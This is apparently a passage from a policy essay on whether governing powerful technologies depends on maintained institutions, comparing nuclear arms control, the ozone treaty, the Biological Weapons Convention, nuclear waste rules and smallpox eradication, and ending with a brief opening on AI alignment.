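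### When institutions last too long

Counts of dead organisations can exaggerate how much cooperation has ended. *Governance abhors a vacuum* (Dijkstra, Debre and Heinkelmann-Wild, 2023) examines what happened after 26 major international organisations ended. Only five disappeared entirely. Other bodies fully replaced nine and took over some of the functions and assets of another 12. For example, the International Institute of Agriculture in Rome effectively stopped work in 1939. States founded the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization in 1943, and it later moved its headquarters to Rome. The two datasets the paper compares differ on what became of a fifth of the organisations that ended. One records the League of Nations as dead and the other as replaced.

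These replacements are evidence against the claim that institutions often vanish, but weaker evidence against the need for upkeep. States had to negotiate new treaties, move staff and archives, and pay for the new bodies, which is upkeep on a large scale even though the old organisations did not survive.

A different objection is that many institutions last too long. The forces that Keohane and others say make institutions durable can also keep them going after they have outlived their purpose. Dijkstra and Debre give the example of NATO, whose members found new uses for its staff and procedures after the Cold War. Kaufman wrote that officials "are not helpless, passive pawns", and that they have very strong motives for preserving their organisations. If this is right, the more common danger may be an organisation that keeps its budget after it has stopped being useful. Its existence can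 also lead people to believe, wrongly, that someone is dealing with a problem.

A stagnant organisation can still be worth keeping, however. Gray (2026), in *Operationalizing Institutional Vitality*, argues that it can preserve legal authority, institutional memory and the means of coordination at fairly low cost, so that they are available if politics changes. The Organisation for European Economic Co-operation, which the United States set up in 1948 to coordinate Marshall Plan aid, lost its main purpose as the aid ran down in the 1950s. Its members kept meeting, although they produced less and failed to agree on a European free trade area. Those meetings gave them a place to negotiate a new role, and in 1961 the organisation became the OECD, which now collects economic data and reviews its members' policies.

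A dormant body can shorten the repair time in the worked example. States that already have a treaty, an office and experienced staff can probably act faster than states that must begin with a founding conference. This works only if the body has kept the people and records it would need. CARICOM's secretariat in 2012 still had an office and a full calendar of meetings, but it had few people ready to replace its senior staff.

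One revival is also weak evidence of how often dormant bodies recover. Eilstrup-Sangiovanni found that most organisations inactive for more than ten years remained so. The European organisation never stopped meeting, so it may have been in much better condition than a body that exists only in a treaty.

Gray therefore recommends finding out why a body is stagnant before trying to reform or close it. Money and recruitment may revive a body that lacks skilled staff if its members want it to act. If they don't, more money will mostly fund meetings rather than action.

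## Three treaty regimes: nuclear arms, ozone and biological weapons

A treaty can fail because nobody maintains it or because its members no longer want what it requires, and these causes can be hard to tell apart from outside. Comparing the controls on nuclear arms, ozone-destroying chemicals and biological weapons helps to distinguish the two causes, because governments have maintained these controls very differently.

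| What the regime runs on | Nuclear non-proliferation | Ozone | Biological weapons |
|---|---|---|---|
| Money | About €150 million a year for inspections | $965 million for 2024–2026 to help poorer countries comply | Around $2 million a year |
| Checks | About 3,000 inspections and other field visits a year | Air-sampling stations run by national science agencies | None |
| Data from members | Accounts of nuclear material | Yearly figures on production and trade | Yearly declarations, from a little over half of members |
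| Meetings | A review every five years, plus the inspectorate's yearly conference | Every year | Every year, but with almost no business since 2022 |
| Revision | New inspection powers bind only states that accept them | A two-thirds vote can tighten limits for everyone | In practice, only by consensus |

The United States and Russia have also limited the size of their own arsenals through separate treaties, with separate inspectors.

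### An agency to argue for arms control

In September 1961 the United States created the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA), whose director could go directly to the president. *A Return to Arms Control and Non-Proliferation Process* (Graham, 2008) explains that the agency was independent of the State Department because diplomats try to keep good relations with other countries, and pressing Pakistan about its nuclear programme or accusing Russia of breaking a treaty makes that harder. In the 1960s the State Department wanted a nuclear force shared with European allies, while ACDA argued almost alone within the government for the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Graham, its general counsel for many years, thinks the treaty might not exist without the agency.

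The agency had powerful critics. The Nixon White House cut its budget by 30 percent in 1973, after a senator attacked the first agreements limiting Soviet and American missiles. A new director rebuilt the agency within a few years, which Graham points out was possible because its structure was still there.

After the Cold War, the case against ACDA became stronger. In *Abolish the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency*, written for the conservative Heritage Foundation, Tierney (1995) argued that existing treaties would take decades to carry out and that too little remained to negotiate to justify a separate agency costing $61.2 million a year. Tierney had worked at ACDA for twelve years and wanted other departments to take over most of its functions. The argument was reasonable at the time, but the treaties it relied on did not last. Of the four it named, the one on intermediate-range missiles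 ended in 2019, one of the two on strategic arms expired in 2009 and the other never took effect. Russia left the fourth, on conventional forces in Europe, in 2023, and NATO members then suspended it.

Senator Jesse Helms, who chaired the Foreign Relations Committee, wanted to merge the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency (ACDA) into the State Department and could hold up a treaty banning chemical weapons. The Clinton administration agreed to the merger partly to get a vote on that treaty, and it took place on April 1, 1999. About 200 ACDA staff moved to the State Department, and none lost their jobs. Under safeguards negotiated by ACDA's leaders, a new under secretary would attend every National Security Council meeting on arms control and could write to the president through the secretary of state, who might add comments but had to pass the letter on.

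These safeguards soon stopped working. Holum, ACDA's last director, wrote in *Revisiting Arms Control Organization, Again*, fourteen years after the merger, that the direct line to the president had "withered away". The next administration's under secretary, John Bolton, disliked formal arms control, and in 2005 the department combined the arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. Technical experts retired or left in frustration, and diplomats on three-year rotations increasingly filled senior posts. When specialists objected to a nuclear deal with India, their concerns went no further than the State Department, although Holum accepts that the deal would almost certainly have gone ahead even if they had.

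The merger had some benefits. Dean Rust, who moved from ACDA to the State Department in 1999, said in an oral history for ADST, an association for diplomatic studies, that his State Department colleagues listened to him more once he was one of them. He still preferred an independent agency, but thought an administration's policies mattered more than its structure. American diplomats negotiated the New START treaty with Russia in 2010, eleven years after ACDA closed, which supports his view.

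In 2025 Secretary of State Marco Rubio announced a 15 percent cut in the department's US-based staff and a plan to merge its two remaining arms control and non-proliferation bureaus. Kimball (2025), in *State Reorganization to Merge Arms Control, Nonproliferation Offices*, counts four earlier reorganizations since the late 1990s and reports officials' worries about losing expertise. Schwartz and Wier (2025), two former officials, support the merger in *One Beneficial Idea in the Trump Administration's Plans* because the bureaus' work overlapped. Both had offices for biological weapons, for example. They expected funding and staff to matter more than the number of bureaus, and saw Russia's and China's lack of interest in agreements as the main obstacle. But a government that decides to negotiate still needs people who know how, and the Arms Control Association's *The Vanishing Infrastructure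 of Arms Control* (2026) lists trained staff, routines and professional relationships among the losses when the Arms Control and Disarmament Agency closed. Without them, repairing a failed treaty would take longer, even if their absence did not cause the failure.

### Counting plutonium

The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT), which took effect in 1970, recognises five nuclear-armed states and bars its other members from acquiring nuclear weapons. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) check that those members aren't diverting material from reactors and fuel plants to bombs.

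Each state first declares how much nuclear material it holds and where. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency then check its records by weighing containers, measuring radiation and taking samples. Between visits, they rely on cameras and on seals that show whether anyone has opened a container. The agency aims to detect the loss of a "significant quantity", roughly enough for one bomb, which it sets at 8 kilograms of plutonium or 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched uranium. It aims to detect such a loss within about a month if the material is unirradiated and could go straight into a weapon.

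Accounting for plutonium is difficult at large plants. If a plant handles 8,000 kilograms a year and measurements are off by 1 percent, the uncertainty is 80 kilograms, enough for ten bombs. Accounts alone cannot rule out a theft, so inspectors also need cameras and frequent access.

The system has needed revision as well as money. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors learned that Iraq had run a secret weapons programme, partly at a site where they had been checking declared material. The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997, which lets inspectors visit more places and look for undeclared work. About 140 states have brought it into force, but states that refuse it remain under the older rules.

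Inspectors can also do their job without stopping a determined government. In 1992 they found that North Korea's plutonium did not match its declaration. The country left the treaty in 2003 and tested a bomb in 2006. In June 2025 the IAEA's board found that Iran was not complying with its safeguards agreement. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended cooperation with the inspectors.

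That dispute helped cause the treaty's 2026 review conference to fail. According to the Arms Control Association's *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (2026), diplomats from 130 states talked for four weeks without agreeing on an eight-page document. The American delegation insisted on a statement that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran refused it, and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its facilities. The 2022 conference had failed when Russia objected to references to its occupation of a Ukrainian nuclear plant, and the 2015 one when the United States rejected a proposal for a conference on a Middle East free of weapons of mass destruction. Goodman (2026), in *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper*, argues that each meeting deadlocked over a single regional issue and that these conferences should not focus on such issues.

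The conference's president may have been too gloomy in calling a third failure "disastrous for this regime". Members made the treaty permanent in 1995, and inspections continue whether or not a review conference agrees on anything. Several earlier conferences also failed, including the one in 2005. But because of the failures, members have agreed on no joint programme since 2010. The treaty is therefore going without revision and perhaps losing legitimacy, although its inspectors are still funded.

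President Kennedy worried in 1963 that 15 to 25 countries might have nuclear weapons in the 1970s. Nine have them today. The NPT is only part of the reason. South Korea and Taiwan, for example, gave up weapons programmes under heavy pressure from the United States, which also protected them. But the United States needed to know what these countries were doing before it could press them, and inspections were one way to find out.

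### The end of New START

New START limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed strategic warheads each, as counted under its rules. The treaty allowed each side 18 on-site inspections a year. Both sides also exchanged detailed data twice a year and notified each other when they moved or changed missiles and bombers. By early 2023 they had sent more than 25,000 notices and carried out 328 inspections.

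Verification under New START ended before the treaty's limits did. Inspections stopped in March 2020 because of COVID-19, and Russia refused to resume them in 2022, after its full-scale invasion of Ukraine had led to Western sanctions. In February 2023 Russia suspended its participation in the treaty, which ended the data exchanges, but promised to respect the limits. The State Department reported in January 2025 that Russia might have gone slightly over the warhead limit for parts of 2024, but it could not be sure without inspections.

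New START allowed one extension of up to five years, which the United States and Russia used in 2021, so it expired in February 2026. President Putin had offered to keep to the central limits while the two countries negotiated a replacement. The Arms Control Association's *A New Start, or More False Promises on Nuclear Disarmament?* (2026) reports that President Trump turned this down and that his administration called instead for a new era of arms control that included China. Lewis and Stein (2026), in *(Just Like) New START is Over*, mention a reported handshake deal to do nothing drastic for six months. When those six months ended, *Как американское «лучшее» стало врагом хорошего* (2026), in the Russian newspaper Kommersant, reported that the two countries had no dialogue on the subject.

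The American, Russian and Chinese leaders met in Shenzhen on November 19, 2026. They repeated that nobody can win a nuclear war and promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks. The Korea Times' *Trump, Xi and Putin release 'peace declaration' from unprecedented summit* (2026) reports that the leaders set no timetable and announced no arms control talks. The five oldest nuclear powers have had a formal dialogue of this sort since 2010, but the Arms Control Association, which campaigns for disarmament, says the dialogue has produced no tangible results.

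New START broke down because of a war and because the two governments' leaders wanted different things, not because of neglect. Its inspectors were skilled and well funded, and both governments could have afforded to continue. Upkeep had made the treaty easier to trust while both governments wanted it, but it did not give them a reason to stay committed.

### Fear, taboo and the weapons nobody used

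Nobody has used a nuclear weapon in war since August 1945. Treaty regimes can't be the whole explanation, because no treaty limited American and Soviet strategic missiles until 1972, after the Berlin and Cuban crises.

The most familiar alternative explanation is deterrence. If each side can destroy the other even after a surprise attack, neither gains by striking first. Such a standoff is self-enforcing, so it is probably the best counterexample to the strong reading of the claim that governing powerful technologies depends on continually maintained institutions.

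But deterrence is expensive and risky. The Congressional Budget Office estimated in 2025 that American nuclear forces would cost $946 billion over ten years. That is about $95 billion a year, several hundred times what the IAEA spends on inspections. Submarines must stay hidden, warning systems must work and crews must be reliable. In September 1983 a Soviet satellite system falsely reported an American missile attack, and the officer on duty, Stanislav Petrov, judged it a false alarm. Because deterrence depends on such judgements, it could fail even after working for decades.

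Deterrence also doesn't explain why nuclear powers have not used nuclear weapons against enemies who could not retaliate with them. In *The Nuclear Taboo* (2007), the political scientist Nina Tannenwald studied American decisions in Korea, Vietnam and the 1991 Gulf War. She found that officials increasingly treated nuclear weapons as unacceptable, whatever their military value. In 1953 President Eisenhower and his secretary of state, John Foster Dulles, agreed that they would have to destroy the taboo on atomic weapons, but they failed. Tannenwald gives much of the credit for the taboo to anti-nuclear campaigners and to non-nuclear states that kept raising the subject at the United Nations, so the norm came partly from organised effort.

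Daryl Press, Scott Sagan and Benjamin Valentino tested how strong the norm is among the American public in *Atomic Aversion* (2013). Their subjects read an invented news story in which the United States could destroy a terrorist nuclear laboratory in Syria with conventional or nuclear weapons. About a fifth of respondents preferred the nuclear strike when both options were equally likely to work, and about half did when the nuclear strike was twice as likely to work. In a later experiment by Sagan and Valentino, a majority approved of dropping a nuclear bomb on an Iranian city to avoid a ground invasion that would kill 20,000 American soldiers.

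Survey respondents don't bear a president's responsibility, and Tannenwald's evidence is mostly about officials. But the experiments do suggest that public opinion would not restrain a president who thought a nuclear strike would save American lives. If so, the norm depends on leaders and their advisers, who change, and its age doesn't guarantee that it will hold.

Controlling nuclear arms means limiting their spread and number as well as preventing their use. Deterrence gives states without the bomb a reason to want one, and it did not limit the superpowers' arsenals, which brought the world total to about 70,000 warheads in 1986. Treaties, unilateral cuts and the end of the Cold War had reduced that total to roughly 12,000 by 2025. So fear and taboo probably explain non-use better than any organisation does, while inspections and treaties did more to slow the spread of the weapons and reduce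 their number.

### A treaty that its members can tighten by vote

Chlorofluorocarbons, or CFCs, were once common in refrigerators, spray cans and foam. They drift up to the stratosphere, where sunlight releases their chlorine, which destroys the ozone that blocks harmful ultraviolet light. In 1985 British scientists reported that the ozone over Antarctica was thinning drastically every spring. In 1987 governments signed the Montreal Protocol, which at first required only that CFC production be halved by the end of the century.

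Members then tightened the treaty quickly. In 1990 they agreed to end CFC production by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the date for richer countries forward to 1996. They could do this through "adjustments", which tighten the limits on chemicals the treaty already covers. If members can't reach consensus on an adjustment, two-thirds of those voting can adopt it, provided that this includes a majority of the developing countries and a majority of the others. The adjustment binds every member after six months, without parliaments having to ratify it. Members have almost always reached consensus, but a country that wants to block a change knows the others could outvote it.

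Adding a new chemical to the Montreal Protocol requires an amendment, which binds only the countries that ratify it. Members needed one in 2016 because many manufacturers had replaced CFCs with hydrofluorocarbons, which don't deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases.

Expert panels supply the reasons for these changes. One assesses the atmosphere, another the effects of ultraviolet light, and a third the available technology and its economics. They report at least every four years. The technology panel includes engineers from the industries that use the chemicals. This might give those industries too much influence over the panel, but the engineers also know which substitutes work in a factory.

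A fund covers the extra cost to developing countries of complying with the treaty. For example, if converting a refrigerator factory costs $3 million and the new equipment will save $1 million, the fund may pay the other $2 million. China and India joined the treaty only after richer members had agreed to create the fund. Donors refill it every three years, and it has received more than $4 billion since 1991. The treaty also penalizes countries that stay out by barring members from trading the controlled chemicals with them. Every UN member state has now joined, and together they have phased out about 99 percent of the ozone-depleting substances the treaty originally targeted.

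### An unexplained rise in CFC-11

In May 2018, Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported in *Nature* that the decline of CFC-11, which manufacturers used to make insulating foam, had slowed by about half after 2012. They measure the gas at remote stations for the US National Oceanic and Atmospheric Administration. The decline should have been steady, since members had reported almost no production after 2010. Leaks from old refrigerators and buildings could not easily account for the change. Montzka's team estimated that annual emissions had risen by about 13,000 tonnes, and they suspected new production.

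The Environmental Investigation Agency, a campaign group, then contacted foam companies in China. In July 2018 it reported that 18 of them admitted using CFC-11, often because it was cheaper than the legal alternatives. A team led by Matthew Rigby independently traced much of the gas by combining measurements from stations in South Korea and Japan with models of the wind. Annual emissions from eastern China had risen by about 7,000 tonnes, mostly around the provinces of Shandong and Hebei. This rise accounted for at least 40 to 60 percent of the global increase, but nobody has established where the rest came from.

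The Chinese government questioned how much illegal production there could be, but it inspected foam makers, shut down illegal producers and promised more monitoring. Annual global emissions fell by about 18,000 tonnes between 2018 and 2019, and emissions from eastern China returned to roughly their earlier level. This was a very good result for a treaty that cannot send inspectors into factories.

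It still took more than five years after the emissions began to rise for the breach to be made public. The treaty's own data did not show it, because members report their own production. It was detected because American and other science agencies had kept measuring a gas whose production was supposed to have ended, using budgets that the treaty does not control. The stations in South Korea and Japan also happened to be downwind of the source. Large parts of the world had no station close enough to trace similar emissions, so an illegal producer elsewhere might have remained unidentified.

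### How much cheap substitutes explain

A sceptic might say that the ozone treaty succeeded because obeying it was easy. Legal scholar Cass Sunstein's *Of Montreal and Kyoto* (2007) cites official American estimates from the 1980s that put the cost of cutting CFCs at $21 billion and the benefit, mostly from fewer skin cancer deaths, at about $1.4 trillion even if the United States had acted alone. By those estimates the United States, the world's largest economy, gained by acting whatever other countries did, so it faced no prisoner's dilemma. DuPont, the largest CFC producer, could also expect to sell the replacements, which few rivals could make.

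However, the development of substitutes depended partly on regulation. DuPont had cut back its research around 1980, when regulation seemed unlikely, and said in 1986 that replacements could be ready in about five years if rules created a market for them. The political scientist Edward Parson argues in *Protecting the Ozone Layer* (2003) that the treaty's technology panels then sped up the transition by getting rival firms to share what worked. The rules and the substitutes helped each other, so the low costs were not entirely separate from the institution.

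The Chinese foam makers had legal alternatives to CFC-11 but still saved money by using the banned chemical, which also shows that having a substitute does not end the temptation to cheat. But saving a few thousand dollars on foam is a weak motive compared with a government's fear of a nuclear-armed neighbour. Cheap substitutes probably explain why the treaty was possible and why few governments have wanted to leave. The treaty's votes, fund and monitoring better explain why members went from a halving to a near-complete phase-out, and why the CFC-11 breach ended.

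### A ban with no inspectors

The Biological Weapons Convention (BWC) bans its members from developing, producing or keeping biological weapons. When it opened for signature in 1972, it had no means of checking compliance. The United States had renounced biological weapons in 1969, partly because they were slow, unpredictable and of little use to a country with nuclear arms. Verification therefore seemed less urgent than it would have for missiles.

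The Soviet Union helped draft the Biological Weapons Convention and was one of its three depositaries. Soon after signing, it expanded its weapons programme, partly behind Biopreparat, a supposedly civilian organisation. *The Soviet Biological Weapons Program* (Milton Leitenberg and Raymond Zilinskas, 2012) describes an enterprise that employed tens of thousands of people and worked on anthrax, plague and smallpox.

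In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed more than 60 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. American officials suspected the truth but had no right to visit the plant. The Biological Weapons Convention lets members complain to the UN Security Council, but the Soviet Union held a veto there. A senior scientist, Vladimir Pasechnik, defected in 1989 and described the Soviet biological weapons programme to British intelligence. President Yeltsin acknowledged the programme in 1992, after it had violated the convention for almost two decades. In 1994 Matthew Meselson and colleagues showed that the victims had been in a narrow zone downwind of the plant.

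Inspectors might not have prevented it. A chemical weapons stockpile fills warehouses, but a laboratory can regrow a biological agent from a vial, using fermenters that can also make vaccines. But a programme as large as Biopreparat would have been hard to hide from inspectors who visited regularly and could take samples. The chemical weapons treaty, which took effect in 1997, has an organisation with about 500 staff, and by 2023 its inspectors had verified the destruction of every stockpile that members had declared. Syria hid some of its chemical weapons from them, but governments at least had experts and agreed procedures for investigating.

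The Biological Weapons Convention has a support unit of about four people, which helps member states with meetings and paperwork. Governments began negotiating a legally binding system of declarations and visits in the 1990s. The United States rejected the draft in 2001, arguing that it would not catch cheats and would expose American companies and defence laboratories, and the talks stopped.

### Five days left to negotiate

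Members returned to the subject in 2022. *Strengthening the Biological Weapons Convention* (Littlewood and Lentzos, 2024) lists as one cause Russia's accusations that year of biological weapons activity by the United States and Ukraine. The convention had no accepted way to check these accusations. Members set up a working group to recommend measures on seven topics, including verification and scientific advice. The group must report to a review conference in 2027.

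By the end of August 2026, delegates had agreed, formally or informally, on 93.5 percent of the draft text, according to BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The final day of the penultimate session and some reflections* (2026). They had five working days left, scheduled for December 7 to 11, but everything still depended on agreement on the whole document. BioWeapons Prevention Project's *The Ninth Session of the BWC Working Group* (2026) names Iran and Russia as the two countries that had raised objections in recent sessions, while most others broadly supported the draft. The United States also objected during the August session to letting outside donors such as the European Union pay into a proposed trust fund, and questioned wording about legally binding verification.

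Some disagreements concern real interests. The Nuclear Threat Initiative's *Biological Risks Are Growing. The BWC is Working to Keep Up* (2026) reports that some states want easier access to biological materials and technology for peaceful use, while others want to keep their right to refuse exports that might help a weapons programme. Other disagreements are about procedure. According to UNIDIR (2026), the UN's disarmament research institute, the members' annual meetings are supposed to manage budgets and consider the support unit's annual report, but Russia has objected to the terms on which observers may attend. The BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reports that this prevented members from adopting rules of procedure, and that the meetings since 2022 had done little beyond scheduling the next year's work. Because members decide by consensus, one government can block routine upkeep without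 leaving the treaty or openly opposing it.

Even if states reach an agreement, they would have to fund it. BioWeapons Prevention Project (2025) reports estimates that the first phase of strengthening the convention would cost two to three times the convention's current budget. That would still be only a few million dollars a year, but many governments refuse any growth in spending on international bodies. The president of the 2022 conference warned in August that without agreement "the whole process risks imploding". Some delegates had begun to discuss using the 1925 Geneva Protocol, which bans the use of biological weapons, as another forum.

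Biological weapons have not spread widely, which is a better record than the convention's budget would suggest. The BioWeapons Prevention Project gives the convention a major part of the credit. That may be right, since the convention made these weapons disreputable and gave governments a reason to pass national laws against them. But most governments also saw little military use for them, and the convention has no way to detect secret programmes or establish how many exist. Recent advances may also change governments' view of the weapons' military use. The working group's chairman opened the August session by pointing to reports that scientists had used AI to design viruses not previously seen in nature.

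### Why their fates differ

Of the three regimes, those with more upkeep have not consistently been more successful. New START had skilled inspectors and a constant flow of data but is no longer in force, while the BWC has survived for half a century with almost no upkeep. Success seems to depend more on how much governments gain by cheating and how soon others would notice.

A government that breaks the ozone treaty gains a slightly cheaper refrigerant or foam, and the gas mixes into air that anyone can sample. Building a nuclear weapon is far more tempting because it may protect a country from invasion, but the work requires large plants and measurable amounts of uranium or plutonium. Most governments have seen little to gain from biological weapons, but those that do see a use for them can hide the work for years. In the fishery example, agreements that would otherwise have held failed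 because breaches were noticed late, and the Soviet biological weapons programme fits this pattern well.

Upkeep matters most where it changes one of those two conditions. IAEA inspections make diversion easier to notice, the ozone fund makes compliance cheaper, and atmospheric measurements made a hidden breach public. ACDA did not directly change either condition. It provided expertise and an advocate inside one government, which helped when a president was interested but achieved little otherwise.

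The rules for revision are probably the next most important difference. The ozone treaty's members can tighten limits without waiting for the least willing government. NPT members have been unable to agree on a joint programme since 2010, and a few BWC members can hold up the rest. But this difference is partly an effect of the others, because governments accept majority votes more readily when they have little to lose. The United States and Russia would be very unlikely to let two-thirds of the world's countries set the size of their arsenals, even though the same rule worked well for refrigerants.

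## Whether technical design or AI itself could replace upkeep

Substitutes for CFCs made the ozone treaty much easier to keep. In some cases a better design might remove a danger entirely, leaving nothing to maintain. The physicist Alvin Weinberg, who directed Oak Ridge National Laboratory, made the best-known case for such technical fixes. He later explained why nuclear energy would need more than technical fixes.

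### Weinberg's two arguments

Weinberg (1966), in *Will Technology Replace Social Engineering?*, argued that social problems are hard to solve because many people have to change their behavior. Technical projects need far fewer decisions. President Kennedy decided almost alone to send astronauts to the moon, and an engineer who joined the wartime atomic bomb project did not have to decide again before each experiment. Weinberg therefore looked for "Quick Technological Fixes", which take people as they are and change the technology instead.

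One of his examples, contraception, shows how a fix can reduce upkeep. A woman on the pill has to remember it every day, while an intrauterine device (IUD) requires one decision and one visit to a clinic. The Indian government was supplying five million IUDs a year and hoped to cut annual births from 20 million to 13 million. The campaign faltered within a few years, partly because IUDs required more medical care than the pill and clinics could not look after the women who had pain or bleeding.

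Weinberg accepted that technological fixes have limits and tend to replace one social problem with another. He thought the hydrogen bomb had come close to solving the problem of war by making it suicidal, but he called the resulting peace "metastable", meaning that it could last for years and still collapse after a disturbance. He concluded that technology would never replace social reform but could give reformers more time.

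Six years later, in *Social Institutions and Nuclear Energy* (1972), Weinberg described nuclear power as a "Faustian bargain". It offered almost unlimited energy but required "a vigilance and a longevity of our social institutions" to which people were not accustomed. His two positions are more consistent than they seem, because in 1966 he had presented cheap nuclear energy as a fix for water shortages and dirty air, and in 1972 he described the new problem that this fix would create.

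### Reactors that depend less on their operators

At Three Mile Island in 1979, a valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. The operators misread their instruments and cut back the emergency water supply, and part of the core melted. Weinberg wrote in *Nuclear Energy* that he had been comfortable with the industry's record until then, although he had long worried about the siting, design, management and operation of its plants. In the 1980s he and his colleagues studied "inherently safe" reactors, which would rely on physics rather than on people or pumps working quickly and correctly.

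One of these was a Swedish design called PIUS. A reactor core still produces heat after the chain reaction stops, so it needs cooling for a long time. In PIUS, the core would sit at the bottom of a large pool of water containing boron, which stops the chain reaction by absorbing neutrons. In normal operation, the flow from the pumps would keep the pool water out of the core. If the pumps failed, the pool water would flow in, shut the reactor down and cool it for about a week without any action by operators.

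Such a reactor would remove the need for operators to respond correctly within minutes, which is probably the hardest thing to guarantee. But someone would still have to add water after a week, and staff would have to keep the boron at the right concentration, inspect the vessel, guard the fuel and find somewhere to put the waste.

Nobody built PIUS, but Weinberg (2003), in *New Life for Nuclear Power*, still expected inherently safe designs to keep evolving. He also noted that existing reactors were lasting much longer than people had expected, so a safer design can spend decades operating alongside older ones that need as much vigilance as ever.

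Supporters of molten-salt reactors, which Weinberg's laboratory developed, argue that these reactors would end the Faustian bargain. The fuel is already liquid, and if it overheats it can drain into tanks where the chain reaction stops. Oak Ridge ran an experimental reactor of this type from 1965 to 1969 and then left the fuel in its drain tanks. In 1994 investigators found that uranium had escaped from the tanks as a gas and collected in a charcoal filter, enough to raise fears of an accidental chain reaction. The leftover fuel still needed upkeep, even though the design had made the reactor safer to run.

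The public also has to believe that a safer design is safe. Voters had rejected proposals for a nuclear moratorium by two to one, but in *Outline for An Acceptable Nuclear Future* Weinberg thought that a main source of energy could not survive if a third of the public feared or rejected it. Engineers can make a meltdown much less likely, but people who can't check the calculations themselves have to trust someone else to do it.

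### A hundred years of guards

American rules on nuclear waste come closer than most laws to stating how long an institution can be trusted. The Code of Federal Regulations' *Licensing Requirements for Land Disposal of Radioactive Waste* (1982) covers low-level waste, such as contaminated equipment, and allows only a state or the federal government to own a disposal site. After the site closes, the owner must control access, monitor the surroundings and do minor repairs. But planners may not rely on these controls for more than 100 years after the owner takes over.

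The rules classify the waste by how hazardous it will still be when the guards leave. Class A and Class B waste must decay to an acceptable level within the century. Class C waste will take longer, so operators must bury it at least five metres deep or under barriers designed to keep people out for 500 years. Cesium-137, for example, loses half its radioactivity about every 30 years. A cubic metre of waste at the Class B limit contains 44 curies of cesium-137, which falls to about 4.4 after a century. At the Class C limit it contains 4,600 curies, which falls to about 460 after a century and less than 0.05 after 500 years.

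For this kind of waste the fix is almost complete, because the danger disappears by itself and the institution only has to last until it does. Under the rules, a closed site should need no pumping or major rebuilding in the meantime, only simple tasks such as checking instruments, mending fences and mowing grass. The operator must show in advance that there will be money to pay for this work.

Plutonium is much harder to deal with. Plutonium-239 has a half-life of about 24,000 years, so more than 99 percent of it is left after a century of guarding. For spent fuel and other long-lived waste, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) set a similar limit in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Assurance requirements* (2006). Active controls should continue for as long as practicable, but a site's safety calculations cannot count on them after 100 years. The section exempts sites regulated by the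 Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) but applies to the Waste Isolation Pilot Plant in New Mexico, where the government buries plutonium-contaminated waste from weapons work in a salt bed about 650 metres down. The Code's *Active institutional controls* repeats the limit for that site.

The salt slowly closes around the drums and seals them in. The main remaining danger is that someone will drill into them. Warning markers and archives may help, but the rule reproduced in J. J. Keller's *Passive institutional controls* lets planners count on them for several hundred years at most, and never to prevent all drilling. The EPA therefore tells planners to avoid places with valuable minerals. The agency explained in the Federal Register in 1985 that it chose to judge containment over 10,000 years because this was long enough to favour sites whose natural features would hold the waste.

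The 100-year limit is a safety margin, not a measurement of how long governments last or a prediction that control will end after a century. EPA guidance reproduced by CustomsMobile commits the federal government to keeping ownership of the sites for long-lived waste, but planners must show that the site would be safe even if that commitment failed. The NRC described the length of time that planners could rely on government control as one of the more judgemental parts of its rule, and held workshops to help settle it.

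Institutions still have to run a site safely until it closes. In February 2014 a drum burst in the New Mexico repository because workers at Los Alamos had packed it with the wrong kind of cat litter, which reacted with the waste. The accident contaminated part of the mine and stopped disposal for almost three years. Other government plans depend on people for much longer than a century. In the 1990s the Department of Energy planned to leave some contamination in the ground at former weapons factories and rely on land-use restrictions, although some of it would be dangerous for thousands of years. A technical fix can be too expensive to use everywhere, and the remaining sites then depend on upkeep, whether or not anyone expects it to last.

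The rules need revision too. In June 2026 the NRC proposed allowing land disposal of some waste more radioactive than Class C. According to Nuclear News' *NRC to issue new Part 61 rules for low-level waste disposal* (2026), sites that take significant amounts of long-lived material would have to show they could meet the standards for 10,000 years, and other sites for 1,000. Nuclear Innovation Alliance (2026) listed December 15, 2026, as the planned date for the final rule.

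### What remained after smallpox

The eradication of smallpox is probably the best example of people removing a danger almost completely, although smallpox is a disease and not a technology. The World Health Organization (WHO) began an intensified campaign in 1967, when the disease still infected more than ten million people a year. The virus had weaknesses that few others share. It infects only humans, so animals cannot reintroduce it. Most patients develop an obvious rash, and one dose of a cheap vaccine protects people for years. Health workers looked for cases and vaccinated everyone around each patient. The last natural infection occurred in Somalia in October 1977.

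The campaign to eradicate smallpox cost about $300 million, and countries have saved far more by ending routine vaccination. But some laboratories still had the virus. In 1978 Janet Parker, a photographer at the University of Birmingham's medical school, died of smallpox after catching it in a building that housed a smallpox laboratory. Laboratories then destroyed their samples or sent them elsewhere, until only two official stocks remained, in Atlanta and in Koltsovo, Siberia. WHO teams inspect both stocks. Governments have repeatedly put off destroying them, mainly because some scientists want the virus for testing drugs and vaccines. In 2014 staff found forgotten vials of the virus from the 1950s in a storage room near Washington, and some of it was still alive.

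Destroying the official stocks of smallpox virus would no longer be enough to prevent the disease from returning. In 2018 Canadian researchers reported that they had assembled horsepox, a close relative of smallpox, from pieces of DNA ordered from a company. The genetic sequence of smallpox is public, so keeping the disease away now depends partly on companies checking DNA orders for dangerous sequences, a safeguard nobody needed in 1980. This is another case of drift, since the arrangements for guarding freezers stayed much the same while the ways of obtaining the virus changed.

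Eradication also made any new outbreak more dangerous, because most people alive today have never had the vaccine. Governments keep stocks of it and train some doctors to recognise a disease they have never seen. This is far less work than vaccinating every child in the world, but it is easier to neglect because finance ministers see no patients who benefit from it.

### Would aligned AI be a one-time fix?

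AI alignment means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its developers or users intend. If a company found a reliable way to do this, much of the danger from AI might disappear, as the danger from decaying waste does, and inspectors would have less to do.

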